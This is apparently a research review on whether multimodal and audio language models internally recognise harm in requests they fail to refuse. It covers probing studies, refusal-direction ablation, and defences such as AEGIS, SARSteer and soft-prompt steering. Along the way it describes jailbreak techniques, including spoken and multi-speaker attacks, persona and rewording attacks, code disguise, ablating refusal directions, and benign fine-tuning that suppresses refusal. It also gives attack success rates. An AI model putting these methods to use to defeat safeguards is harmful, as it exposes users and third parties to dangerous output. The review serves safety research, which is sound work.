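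In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found such shortcuts in all five benchmarks they examined. They also paired harmless and harmful requests with identical photographs, so that the picture could not indicate which requests were harmful. But a probe could then distinguish them by their wording, reaching an AUROC of 0.96 when the model was given a plain grey image instead of the photograph.

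One test uses four versions of each case. A safe scene and a hazardous scene each appear once with a request to act and once with a request to describe. Only the hazardous scene with the request to act is unsafe. A probe that uses information about only the scene, or only the request, can't rank the unsafe version first in more than half of the cases.

When both the words and the picture were available, a linear probe on the last input token ranked the harmful input first in 95.8% of groups in Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% in SmolVLM2, a small open model. The probe did best in intermediate layers. In the last layer examined, the figures fell to 83.1% and 55.6%.

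This shows that the hidden states contain the information a detector needs, but not that the model has combined the information from the picture and the text. Suppose a probe gives one point for a hazardous scene and one point for a request to act. The unsafe version scores two and the others score one or zero, so the probe ranks it first even if the model has never connected the two. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested this possibility by running the picture and the text through the model separately and joining the two hidden states. A probe on the joined states still succeeded in 93.0% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% for SmolVLM2, so processing the picture and text together added only 2.8 and 7.1 percentage points.

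A signal that can be read inside a model also need not be the one that controls refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* studied models already trained to refuse requests that are harmful only when the text and image are combined. It found internal directions that distinguish these requests from their harmless parts, but removing those directions mostly left refusal intact or made the output incoherent.

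### From seeing the hazard to judging it

A model can miss harm that comes from combining the words and the picture at three points. The encoder may not convey the relevant content of the picture. The backbone may receive that content but not connect it with the request. Or the model may represent the combined meaning without treating it as harmful.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built a benchmark that helps separate these failures. In 60 pairs of inputs, the request stays the same and only one region of the picture changes, such as a traffic light turning red or a crack appearing in a helmet. In another 57 pairs, the picture stays the same and one word changes, as when a user asks about standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. The models judged whether each combination was safe. For the image pairs, they also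 answered a factual question about the changed detail, such as whether the light was red.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B together judged 78 unsafe pictures to be safe. In 61 of those cases, they answered the factual question correctly. In 54, they also answered it correctly for the safe picture, so lucky guesses probably explain few of the results. Among newer models, Gemma-4-26B answered the factual question correctly for 25 of the 32 hazards it missed, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B did so for 22 of 24.

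The encoder must therefore have conveyed most of these hazards. In the 17 cases where the older models got the fact wrong, the encoder may have lost the detail or the backbone may have failed to find it. Other evidence suggests that visual tokens often carry the necessary information. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes on visual tokens that came before the request, using VSCBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe scenes in which image size doesn't indicate which scenes are unsafe. The probes ranked unsafe images above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, even on images they hadn't been trained on.

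The answer may be different for small or obscured details. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) introduces a dataset of more than 4,500 posts for comparing what people and models perceive when a picture disguises part of its message.

The factual question has a limitation of its own, because it tells the model where to look. A model that can confirm that a light is red may not have taken the colour into account when the user asked about crossing. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues therefore followed the hazard through the hidden states. They copied states from the safe version of an input into the unsafe version and measured how much of the "safe" verdict returned:

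$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability that the model labels the input safe. $R$ is 0 if the copied states change nothing and 1 if they fully restore the verdict.

For image pairs that the models judged correctly, information about the hazard reached the verdict indirectly, through the text tokens. In the early layers, copying the visual tokens of the changed region had a large effect. In the middle layers, copying the text tokens after the image mattered more. The words were the same in both versions, so their representations could differ only because they had attended to the picture. Copying the last input token did almost nothing until 54 to 70% of the way through the layers, after which it restored over 90% of the verdict.

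When the models missed a hazard but could answer the factual question about it, the visual tokens changed as much as they did in correctly judged pairs, but the text tokens after the image changed only 9 to 20% as much. When the models answered the factual question about the same pictures, those text tokens changed 75 to 85% as much. The backbone could therefore retrieve the hazard from the visual tokens when a question named it, but mostly did not when judging safety.

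This is good evidence that the models fail to combine the text and the image, and an intervention supports that explanation. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards by strengthening the attention from the text to the visual tokens that pushed the model most towards an unsafe verdict. Three other corrections, including a change to the threshold for calling an input unsafe, recovered at most 18. If the models had detected the full danger and the threshold had just been too lenient, changing it should have worked much better.

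Models' written answers also suggest that they can understand a picture and its caption but miss the harm in the combination. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on harmless pictures with harmless captions that together suggest something harmful. The models described the picture and the caption adequately in at least 87.5% of cases but explained the harm in only 52 to 76%. One model correctly described banknotes emerging from a machine and the caption "look like a million bucks", but missed the allusion to counterfeiting. Asking the models to describe each part before considering the combination raised their scores by 17.5 points on average, although some of the gain came from fewer false alarms. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what it computes internally.

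Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* that a picture's emotional tone enters the text's hidden states in early layers of Gemma 3 and affects the answer through them. Across eight models, the picture's tone affected the safety of answers more than the tone of the words did, and a pleasant picture could weaken the response to risky wording. However, the danger in their scenarios depended on facts about the user that the models never received, such as an allergy, so an unsafe answer does not mean that the model overlooked a harm it could have inferred.

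### Understood but not treated as harmful

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues identified a direction in the hidden states at the last input token that separates safe from unsafe verdicts. This direction was nearly the same whether the hazard came from a word or a picture (cosine similarity 0.92). Removing it in five neighbouring layers eliminated at least 72% of the difference between the two verdicts.

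The direction represents the judgment, not just the answer word. The researchers reversed the instructions so that "Yes" meant unsafe and "No" meant safe, much as Zhao and colleagues did in their reply inversion task. Adding the original direction still moved the verdict towards safe in all 65 pairs tested with Qwen2.5-VL and in 45 of 47 with Gemma 3.

When a model missed a hazard it could see, the last token's representation moved towards unsafe along this direction, but only 13 to 24% as far as in correctly judged pairs. When the model could not answer the factual question, the representation moved 1 to 3% as far. The model's judgment therefore partly reflected the hazards it could see.

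Barrios and Barrios found weak signals of this type in verdicts too. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing trains, and the picture shows either a rail yard from above or a view from the track itself. Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the first picture and 26.9% for the second, so it ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe. On the chat portion of MSSBench, 12 of 14 open models ranked scenes correctly more often than they labelled them correctly. In the two that ranked best, a better threshold would have closed about a third to a half of the gap beyond what chance would produce. Barrios and Barrios caution that ranking the unsafe scene higher doesn't prove that a model has recognised the hazard.

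Another model in the same test, LFM2.5-VL-3B, gives the clearest example of harm understood but not acted on. It gave the view from the track a 70.4% probability of being unsafe. But when the user asked for camera settings, with no instruction to consider safety, it recommended shutter speeds and did not mention the track. This shows that it could recognise the danger when asked, but not whether it did so while answering the camera question. The same uncertainty applies to the verdict direction, because Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced answers to a direct question about safety. They also found that pushing the hidden states towards "unsafe" raised the share of ordinary answers with warnings from 42–53% to 60–82%, so judging safety and answering ordinary questions share at least some of the same signal.

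## Do audio models also register harm that they fail to refuse?

Audio models probably register some of the harm that they fail to refuse, but much of the evidence could also reflect how the test recordings sound or how their requests are phrased. Probes separate harmless speech from harmful spoken jailbreaks that a model answered. Interventions show that refusing a spoken request depends on the language backbone, much as refusing a written one does, but they mainly tested requests that the models refused rather than successful jailbreaks like those used with the probes.

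Speech has been a safety weakness since the early audio-language models. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024) compared Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio with their text backbone, Qwen-7B-Chat. The backbone's attack success rate was below 8%, and both audio models' rates were significantly higher. Asking the harmful questions as speech raised the rate in every model tested, to 57% in Qwen2-Audio, one of the safer ones.

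### The risk-to-refusal gap

Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, asked whether failures to refuse happen before or after the model recognises the harm. They tested six audio-language models: Qwen2-Audio, VITA-1.5, Ultravox v0.5, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral Small and Gemma 4 E4B. The attacks came from three benchmarks (AJailBench, JALMBench and SACRED-Bench) and included distorted sound, disguised or translated requests, and dialogues that spread a request over several speakers.

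To test whether harm could be read from the model's hidden states, the researchers took harmful recordings that the model had answered unsafely and harmless ones that it had answered safely. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer's hidden state at the last input token and measured its AUROC on held-out recordings.

The other measure is the model's tendency to refuse. At each step of the answer, Liao and colleagues converted every layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, as the model itself does only at the top layer. They added up the probabilities of tokens that typically open a refusal and averaged the sum over the answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, this gives

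$$P_\ell = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in R} \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_{\ell,t}\big)_v$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and step $t$, $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and $R$ is the set of refusal openers.

In Qwen2-Audio, harm became increasingly readable in the middle and late layers, but the probability of refusal stayed near zero even in the late layers. The other five models showed a similar pattern. Liao and colleagues call this the risk-to-refusal gap, and conclude that the jailbreaks work because recognising risk does not lead the models to refuse.

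The refusal half of this gap is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose harmful recordings that the models answered, so a low refusal probability at the top layer was almost guaranteed. Averaging over the answer lowers it further. Even a 40-token refusal that opens with "Sorry" would score only 2.5% if refusal openers had no probability after the first step. In the middle layers, a model could also lean towards refusal in a form that doesn't yet correspond to any refusal word. The claim that the model recognises the harm therefore depends almost entirely on the probes.

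### Switching refusal back on

The defence, also named AEGIS, uses the readable signal to trigger refusal. A small network, the risk gate, reads the last input token at a middle layer and outputs a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the layer for each model from the probe results. If the score passes a threshold, adapters in the later layers change the hidden state:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, B_\ell A_\ell h_\ell$$

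$A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are small matrices that Liao and colleagues trained together with the gate, leaving the original model's weights unchanged. The strength $\alpha$ increases step by step until the output meets a set criterion for refusal.

Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included the tested benchmark, and to 2.6% when it didn't. With the tested benchmark included, mistaken refusals rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points on a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

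The averages hide a large difference between models. The table shows unsafe answers in per cent for two of them.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | Benchmark in training | Benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, AJailBench | 12.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, JALMBench | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, SACRED-Bench | 42.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Voxtral Small, AJailBench | 18.9 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
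| Voxtral Small, JALMBench | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.2 |
| Voxtral Small, SACRED-Bench | 26.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

In Voxtral Small, AEGIS stopped fewer than half of the otherwise successful attacks from AJailBench and JALMBench when it had not been trained on those benchmarks. So what the gate learned in this model was partly specific to the benchmarks used in training.

AEGIS's gate selects which inputs the adapters act on. When Liao and colleagues removed it from Qwen2-Audio and left the adapters always on, protection was about as good, but mistaken refusals rose by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 with the gate in place. They take AEGIS's success as a sign that it reconnects the model's risk information with refusal. But the gate is a newly trained classifier, and once it fires, the adapters push the model to refuse. A separate classifier run on the recording could switch on the same adapters. AEGIS's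 success therefore shows that the hidden states contain something useful for sorting these inputs and that the model can still be made to refuse, but not that the model had judged the request harmful.

### What refusing a spoken request depends on

Foo and Lee removed directions from the hidden states and measured the effect on the refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for words that open a refusal with its scores for words that open a compliant answer. They used 588 pairs of spoken prompts in 14 categories of harm, all in synthetic speech. Each pair contains a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject, such as a request to write malware and a question about how incident responders contain it.

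For the main test, they learned each direction from ten categories and tested it on the other four. They ablated the direction for every token, one layer at a time, then rescaled the hidden state to its original length. The more the margin drops, the more the model's tendency to refuse depends on that direction at that layer.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin fell by 7.10 at layer 16 and by a peak of 9.19 at layer 17. At layer 26 of 28, the effect was still about half its peak size. At the projector, where the sound enters the backbone, removing the corresponding direction lowered the margin by only 0.013, about as much as removing a random direction. Removing 16 directions there lowered it by 0.14.

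The model was using the audio, since blanking the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7 in a small test on 16 recordings. So the audio must carry information that matters for refusal, but in a form that these few directions don't capture. Foo and Lee claim only to have found where the margin depends on these directions, not where the model computes refusal.

The layer 16 direction passed two more tests. Adding it to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24. When Foo and Lee ablated the direction and then restored each request's original score along it, they recovered 95% of the lost margin.

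The same direction seems to work for both speech and text. Foo and Lee fed the prompts to the backbone as text, learned a direction from those hidden states, and removed it while the model processed speech. This had 0.99 times the effect of removing the direction learned from speech. On written prompts, the speech direction had 0.73 times the effect of the text direction. The two directions are similar but not identical (cosine similarity 0.76). Shared wording doesn't fully explain the transfer, because the effect was still three quarters as large on 47 paraphrased recordings.

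D'Incà and colleagues likewise found that refusal directions from text can work for images and video, depending on the layer, the steering strength and how well the model aligns the different kinds of input. Every recording in the main speech tests was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt, so the directions may work for speech because the model converts it into something like an internal transcript and then treats it as text.

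### Three cautions about the direction

Foo and Lee give several reasons not to read this direction as the model's judgment of harm. One is that a signal can be readable at a layer where it has little effect. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, ablation barely changed the margin. Later layers may restore what a single ablation removes. Ablating layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, but that range includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself.

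The templated phrasing of the harmless prompts may also explain part of the layer 16 direction's effect. When Foo and Lee learned the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest instead, its effect on the margin fell from 7.10 to 1.79, still far above the 0.03 at layer 8. But in eight control tests that compared harmless prompts only with other harmless prompts, the resulting directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89. Differences unrelated to harm can therefore produce an effect as large as the one found with natural prompts, although 1.79 is near the top of the control range. Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked" rather than specific to harm.

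The third caution is that a lower margin often leaves the written answer unchanged. The table compares the five models at the backbone layer that had the largest effect in the main comparison.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Original margin | Change after ablation | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
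| Voxtral Mini | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox v0.4.1 | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, so they may still have leaned towards refusal after the ablation. The table doesn't show whether they did, because the original margins and the changes come from separate runs. The Audio Flamingo 3 figure isn't comparable with the others, because Foo and Lee learned and tested its direction on the same 41 requests.

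The margin only roughly predicts the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, its sign agreed with a judge's reading of the full text for 81% of 180 answers, and for 70% of those written after an ablation.

The choice of requests limits what we can conclude about unrefused harm even more than these cautions do. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful request when nobody intervened, so its results show what a working refusal depends on, but not whether the same signal remains during a jailbreak.

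### Did the AEGIS probes detect harm or the benchmark?

The phrasing problem is more serious for the AEGIS probes. Phrasing seems to have accounted for much of the effect Foo and Lee found, even though they matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject in the same kind of synthetic voice. Liao and colleagues took their harmful recordings from jailbreak benchmarks, but the harmless recordings they describe for training were spoken versions of harmless prompts from JailbreakBench and everyday instructions written by a language model. A probe could separate these groups by the number of speakers, the language, the distortion or the length of the recording.

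The tests on benchmarks left out of training rule out the simplest version of this objection, since a gate that detected only the peculiarities of its training attacks would miss new ones. But the attacks may share features that plain harmless recordings lack. For example, SACRED-Bench consists of dialogues between several speakers. Without training on it, AEGIS cut unsafe answers on this benchmark to 0.4% or less in Voxtral Small, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4, Gemma 4 and Ultravox. We would expect this result from a gate that detects harm, but also from one that reacts to anything unlike a single clear voice.

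The spoken XSTest shows that the gate doesn't react to every alarming word, but it can't separate these two explanations because its recordings are also plain synthetic readings. A better control would use harmless requests with the same multi-speaker format, distortions or languages as the harmful ones. If the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests, sound and format could not be the reason.

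The same study suggests that the attacks also don't all work the same way. When Liao and colleagues transcribed the recordings and gave Qwen2-Audio the text instead, unsafe answers fell from 42.5% to 3.2% on SACRED-Bench but rose from 16.7% to 31.1% on JALMBench. The model may have failed to understand some of the JALMBench recordings, so some of its safe answers may not have been refusals. On SACRED-Bench, transcription may have made the harm easier to recognise or removed the structure that made the attack work.

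In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used better-matched recordings. They had a language model rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with similar words. For example, a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. They then converted both versions to speech with the same system. In Qwen2-Audio, the representations of harmful and harmless written questions overlapped in the shallow layers and separated in the middle ones. For spoken questions, they were separate at every layer.

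Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate on such harmful questions was 51.6%. If the separation is as clean as Lin and colleagues describe, many of the questions it answered must lie in the harmful group. This is better evidence than the AEGIS probes that models recognise harm they fail to refuse, because the two groups of questions share the same voice and most of their wording. It relies on t-SNE, though, which reduces hidden states to a two-dimensional plot and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The separation in the earliest layers also seems too early to reflect a judgment of harm, and could come from individual words or question length.

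Lin and colleagues then tried to make the models safer by shifting their hidden states along the vector that points from harmful to safe speech. Attack success instead rose from 51.6% to 84.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 72.4% in Kimi-Audio. The researchers think the gap between harmful and safe speech is so wide that it reduces the vector to noise.

Zhao and colleagues' work on text models suggests another explanation for the rise in successful attacks. Subtracting the harmfulness direction made their models classify harmful requests as harmless, which would remove the reason to refuse them. If the same happened in the audio models, the rise would be evidence that they use a harm signal. However, Lin and colleagues also tried a vector from answered to refused harmful requests, which should have increased refusal, and it too raised attack success, to 90.8% and 30.7%. Noise would explain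 that result better. A random vector of the same size would help to decide between the explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

The defence that worked, SARSteer, took its steering vector from text. Lin and colleagues added the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the written part of the input, left the speech unchanged, and measured the average change in the hidden states. To protect harmless requests, they removed from this vector the ten main directions along which harmless speech varies, then steered the model with what remained. Attack success fell to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. This fits Foo and Lee's finding that speech and text share much of their refusal direction, but steering towards refusal can work whether or not the model has recognised the harm. In tests by Liao and colleagues, SARSteer also raised Qwen2-Audio's mistaken refusals by 41.6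 points.

Further training can also make audio models refuse less often while they still detect harm. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training three models on selected harmless audio raised jailbreak success rates from below 10% to as much as 87%. The training suppressed refusal but preserved detection, as it did in text models.

### Text, images and sound together

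Omni-modal models, which take text, images and sound together, have more ways to miss harm. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tested ten of them and found that their defences weakened most when sound and images were combined. Its scoring accounts for inputs that a model fails to understand, so that a failure to understand isn't counted as safe behaviour.

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports that the refusal vector in such models becomes shorter in the middle layers, which it calls "mid-layer dissolution". It also found a refusal direction shared by the different input types. These results suggest that the models keep this direction but their activations move less far along it.

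A shorter vector fits both explanations of a failure to refuse. If the vector is the usual difference between harmful and harmless inputs, it reflects both harm and refusal, and either could have weakened. A probe could also still detect harm despite the shorter vector. If the distance between the two groups and the spread within each group both halve, the probe separates them as well as before. This may be why the middle layers look weak here but informative in the AEGIS study.

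The accompanying defence, OmniSteer, adjusts the strength of the refusal signal. It raised the refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%, but had almost no effect on any of the three benchmarks when Liao and colleagues retrained it on their own data for Qwen2-Audio. A correction that restores the refusal signal for one set of inputs may therefore not do so for spoken jailbreaks.

Models appear to recognise harm less well when tested with direct questions than with the probes. *Safety for Whom?* gave assistants 2,902 harmful spoken requests with first-person video, and counted a request as understood only if the model could identify both the intended action and the resulting harm. The table shows percentages of all requests for five of the nine models that answered in text.

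| Model | Understood, refused | Understood, answered | Not understood, refused | Not understood, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 21.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Most unsafe answers came without this understanding of the harm in all seven open models tested, but with it in two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark. Stronger models' failures may therefore be due less to missing the harm and more to not acting on it, although two closed models are too few to establish a trend.

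VITA-1.5 and Gemma 4 E4B were also tested in the AEGIS study, where Liao and colleagues concluded that the models recognise the risk. *Safety for Whom?* found that VITA gave about 87% of its unsafe answers without understanding the request, and Gemma about two thirds. Its requests differed from those in AEGIS, and many depended on the video. VITA identified the intended action in only 33.7% of cases, so it often failed before it could judge whether the action was harmful. A probe might still detect an alarming word in such a request, which would be enough for a gate like the one in AEGIS, but would not show that the model knew what the user wanted to do and whom it would hurt.

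Omni-modal models do better when the task is to moderate content. *Omni-UBench* (2026) found that seven of them had strong safety awareness and performed competitively with specialised safety filters, without any training for moderation. The filters became less reliable when the harmful intent was hidden across different kinds of input.

The risk of a spoken request can also depend on who is speaking. A request to share one's location publicly is riskier from a child than from an adult. *Safety for Whom?* tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the same requests read by five synthetic voices, two of them childlike. For requests that could harm the speaker, 80.6% of the model's answers to both child voices were unsafe, no fewer than for the adult voices. The test covered only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the model missed the speaker's age or registered it without treating it as a reason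 for caution.

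## Does the model recognise the harm while it is writing the answer?

Models often recognise harm while they are writing it, but most of the evidence comes from text-only models and from answers that state the harm explicitly. A model can recognise such harm from its own text even if it never recognised the harm in the picture.

Most of the probes described so far read the last input token, just before the answer begins. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. Suppose a picture contains the words "engage in cyberbullying" and the user asks for the steps of the activity shown. At first, only the visual tokens contain the harmful content. If the answer begins "To engage in cyberbullying", that content is now in the text as well, and every later hidden state can use it. A probe at the last input token would miss anything the model registers while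 writing the answer.

### Warnings at the end of harmful answers

Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, studied when jailbroken models acknowledge harm. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and from FigStep, another benchmark that puts the harmful request in the image. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "is illegal" and "dangerous", and recorded how far into the answer each one appeared. When they allowed longer answers, the phrases clustered more towards the end. They call this delayed safety awareness. In one of their examples, the cyberbullying request, LLaVA listed eight steps, the last of which was to enjoy the feeling of power, and then warned that cyberbullying is a serious offence.

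It is less clear how often harmful answers end this way. Tang and colleagues plotted the share of harmful answers that contained one of the phrases, and say that awareness grows with the length of the answer, but they give no numbers. The share would be hard to interpret anyway, because their list of phrases includes stock ones, as Wei and colleagues' list of warnings did.

The AAAI 2026 version of *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues) reports that the phrases appear mainly at the start and end of answers and rarely in the middle. Jailbreaks moved them further towards the end.

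The position of a warning is weak evidence of when the model recognised the harm. People often put disclaimers at the end of instructions, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. LLaVA also used the word "cyberbullying" in the first line of its answer, but still wrote all eight steps before the warning.

The hidden states don't fit the name "delayed" very well either. Tang and colleagues plotted them for 600 paired harmful and harmless prompts that had similar text but different pictures. In both models, the harmful and harmless prompts were distinguishable at the start of the answer and less so partway through. The plots don't cover the end of the answer. If the early separation reflects harm and not just the type of picture, the models registered the harm before they wrote anything, and only the warning came late.

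Some models that write out their reasoning before answering also recognise harm early. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found text models that first identified a request as harmful, then overrode that judgment later in their reasoning. *SafeMLRM* (2025) reports the reverse in multimodal reasoning models, where 12.4% of unsafe chains of reasoning ended in a safe answer.

### Why the signal fades partway through

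Work on text models suggests that the harm signal may still be present partway through an answer, but not at the token the model has just written. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token written, as the answer grew longer, with those at a template token that the researchers inserted partway through the answer. This template token normally marks the start of the model's turn.

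As answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became harder to tell apart at the last written token but easier to tell apart at the inserted template token, where linear probes were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. The researchers think refusal training taught models to assess harm at these template tokens because refusals normally begin right after them.

Inserting the tokens also changed what the models wrote. When Gemma 2 9B received the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer as if it had written them itself, it refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four benchmarks. With the template tokens inserted after those 500 tokens, it refused in 79% to 94% of cases. Nobody had trained the model to do this, so it must already have been able to recognise the harm and act on it. But the inserted tokens open a new turn, so the model may be judging the text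 as it would any earlier message in a conversation.

Writing harmful text and recognising it also seem to depend partly on different weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights most responsible for harmful answers left text models largely able to detect and explain harm. A model could therefore plausibly recognise harm in its answer and still continue writing it.

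### A learned prompt that interrupts the answer

Tang and colleagues built a defence that inserts a soft prompt into the answer while the model is writing it. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that are trained directly and need not correspond to any words. Theirs is four tokens long, and training it leaves the model's own weights unchanged. After every 16 tokens of the answer, the system temporarily adds the soft prompt and a classifier reads the resulting hidden state. If the classifier's harm score exceeds 0.8, the soft prompt stays in the text and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise the system removes it and the answer continues.

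The table shows average attack success across three benchmarks and three further attacks, along with results on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability.

| Model | Attack success | MM-Vet score | MM-Vet questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% | 27.9 | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with soft prompt | 5.0% | 28.0 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0% | 52.3 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B with soft prompt | 4.7% | 52.6 | 4.1% |

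The 2025 version of the defence had larger side effects. The MM-Vet score of Qwen2-VL fell from 59.0 to 55.8, its refusals rose from 1.4% to 4.6%, and models wrote about 10% more slowly. The precision and recall that Tang and colleagues report for LLaVA's detector imply that it raised at least one false alarm on about 14% of harmless prompts. A false alarm doesn't always lead to a refusal, though. In one example, the soft prompt appeared in the middle of a description of a dog and a cat, and the model went on describing them. False alarms would probably be more common on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which MM-Vet isn't designed to test.

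The defence works, but this doesn't show that it revives an awareness the model already had. Tang and colleagues trained the soft prompt to make the hidden states of harmful and harmless cases separable, and to make the model refuse when the content was harmful. With the soft prompt, harmful and harmless cases did separate again partway through the answer, but the training had rewarded that separation.

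Training for one goal at a time is more informative. On four tests with LLaVA, average attack success was 78.4% without the defence, 74.7% with the separation goal alone, 19.7% with the refusal goal alone, and 6.2% with both. So a hidden state that the classifier labels harmful did almost nothing by itself to stop the model from answering. The researchers suspect that training for separation alone had merely fitted the soft prompt to the classifier.

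### Harm and refusal in the first 32 tokens

Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately during the answer, in text models. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: ordinary answers to harmless requests, refusals, and harmful answers. To get the harmful answers, they ablated the refusal direction so that the model would comply. The differences between the averages, scaled to length one, give two directions:

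$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

They then scored three kinds of successful jailbreak before the answer, using the usual directions from the prompt, and again during the answer, using the new directions. The results below are for a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm, before | Refusal, before | Both signals, during |
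|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak to moderate |

For reworded requests, the model showed no sign of recognising harm in the prompt, but a strong harm signal appeared while it was writing the answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm in what it is writing, but that the refusal signal arrives too late to change an answer it has already started.

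The refusal signal during the answer is hard to interpret because the two new directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.27 in this layer of Llama and 0.69 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the similarity is positive, the average harmful answer must score higher for refusal than the average harmless one, even if the model has no tendency to stop. The researchers also took each score at the token where it peaked for that kind of jailbreak, so a strong signal may have been brief.

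The harm direction may partly reflect the subject of an answer rather than a judgment that the answer is harmful. It comes from comparing harmful answers about subjects such as bombs with answers to everyday questions, such as one about books on Roman history.

### Training the two signals together

The training method, also named HARC, pushes a model to show both signals whenever a request is harmful. With $h_1$ for the hidden state at the end of the request, $h_2$ for the one at the template token after it, and $v_{\text{harm}}$ and $v_{\text{refusal}}$ now standing for the directions from the prompt, the penalty for a harmful request is

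$$L = \max\big(0,\, m - \cos(h_1, v_{\text{harm}})\big) + \max\big(0,\, m - \cos(h_2, v_{\text{refusal}})\big)$$

The penalty disappears only when both cosines reach the margin $m = 0.5$. For harmless requests, the training instead penalises any positive cosine. A matching penalty applies to the average of the first 32 answer tokens, so that harm that first appears in the answer can also trigger refusal. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

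In Llama 3.1 8B, average attack success across four kinds of jailbreak fell from 0.430 to 0.092. These figures are average compliance scores, not shares of successful attacks. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and Chua and colleagues rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. Mistaken refusals on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, and general ability hardly changed.

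Much of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. On three of the four jailbreaks, the average score fell from 0.492 for the original model to 0.233 after training with only the two further terms. Coupling the signals at the prompt lowered it to 0.120, coupling them in the answer to 0.113, and doing both to 0.120. The harm signal in the answer was therefore useful, but adding it to the signal in the prompt stopped these attacks no better on average than using the prompt signal alone.

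Requests disguised as code improved least, from 0.350 to 0.290. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens a harm signal the model already has but can't create one. Coupling in the answer alone did best on these requests (0.220), as one would expect if their harm becomes visible only once the model starts writing.

### Reading text or understanding the picture?

Chua and colleagues tested no multimodal models and leave them to future work. The part of their method that reads the answer seems the most likely to carry over, because the language backbone writes the answer as text even when the request isn't text. The part that reads the prompt would have the same problem as with code whenever the model fails to detect harm in an image or a recording.

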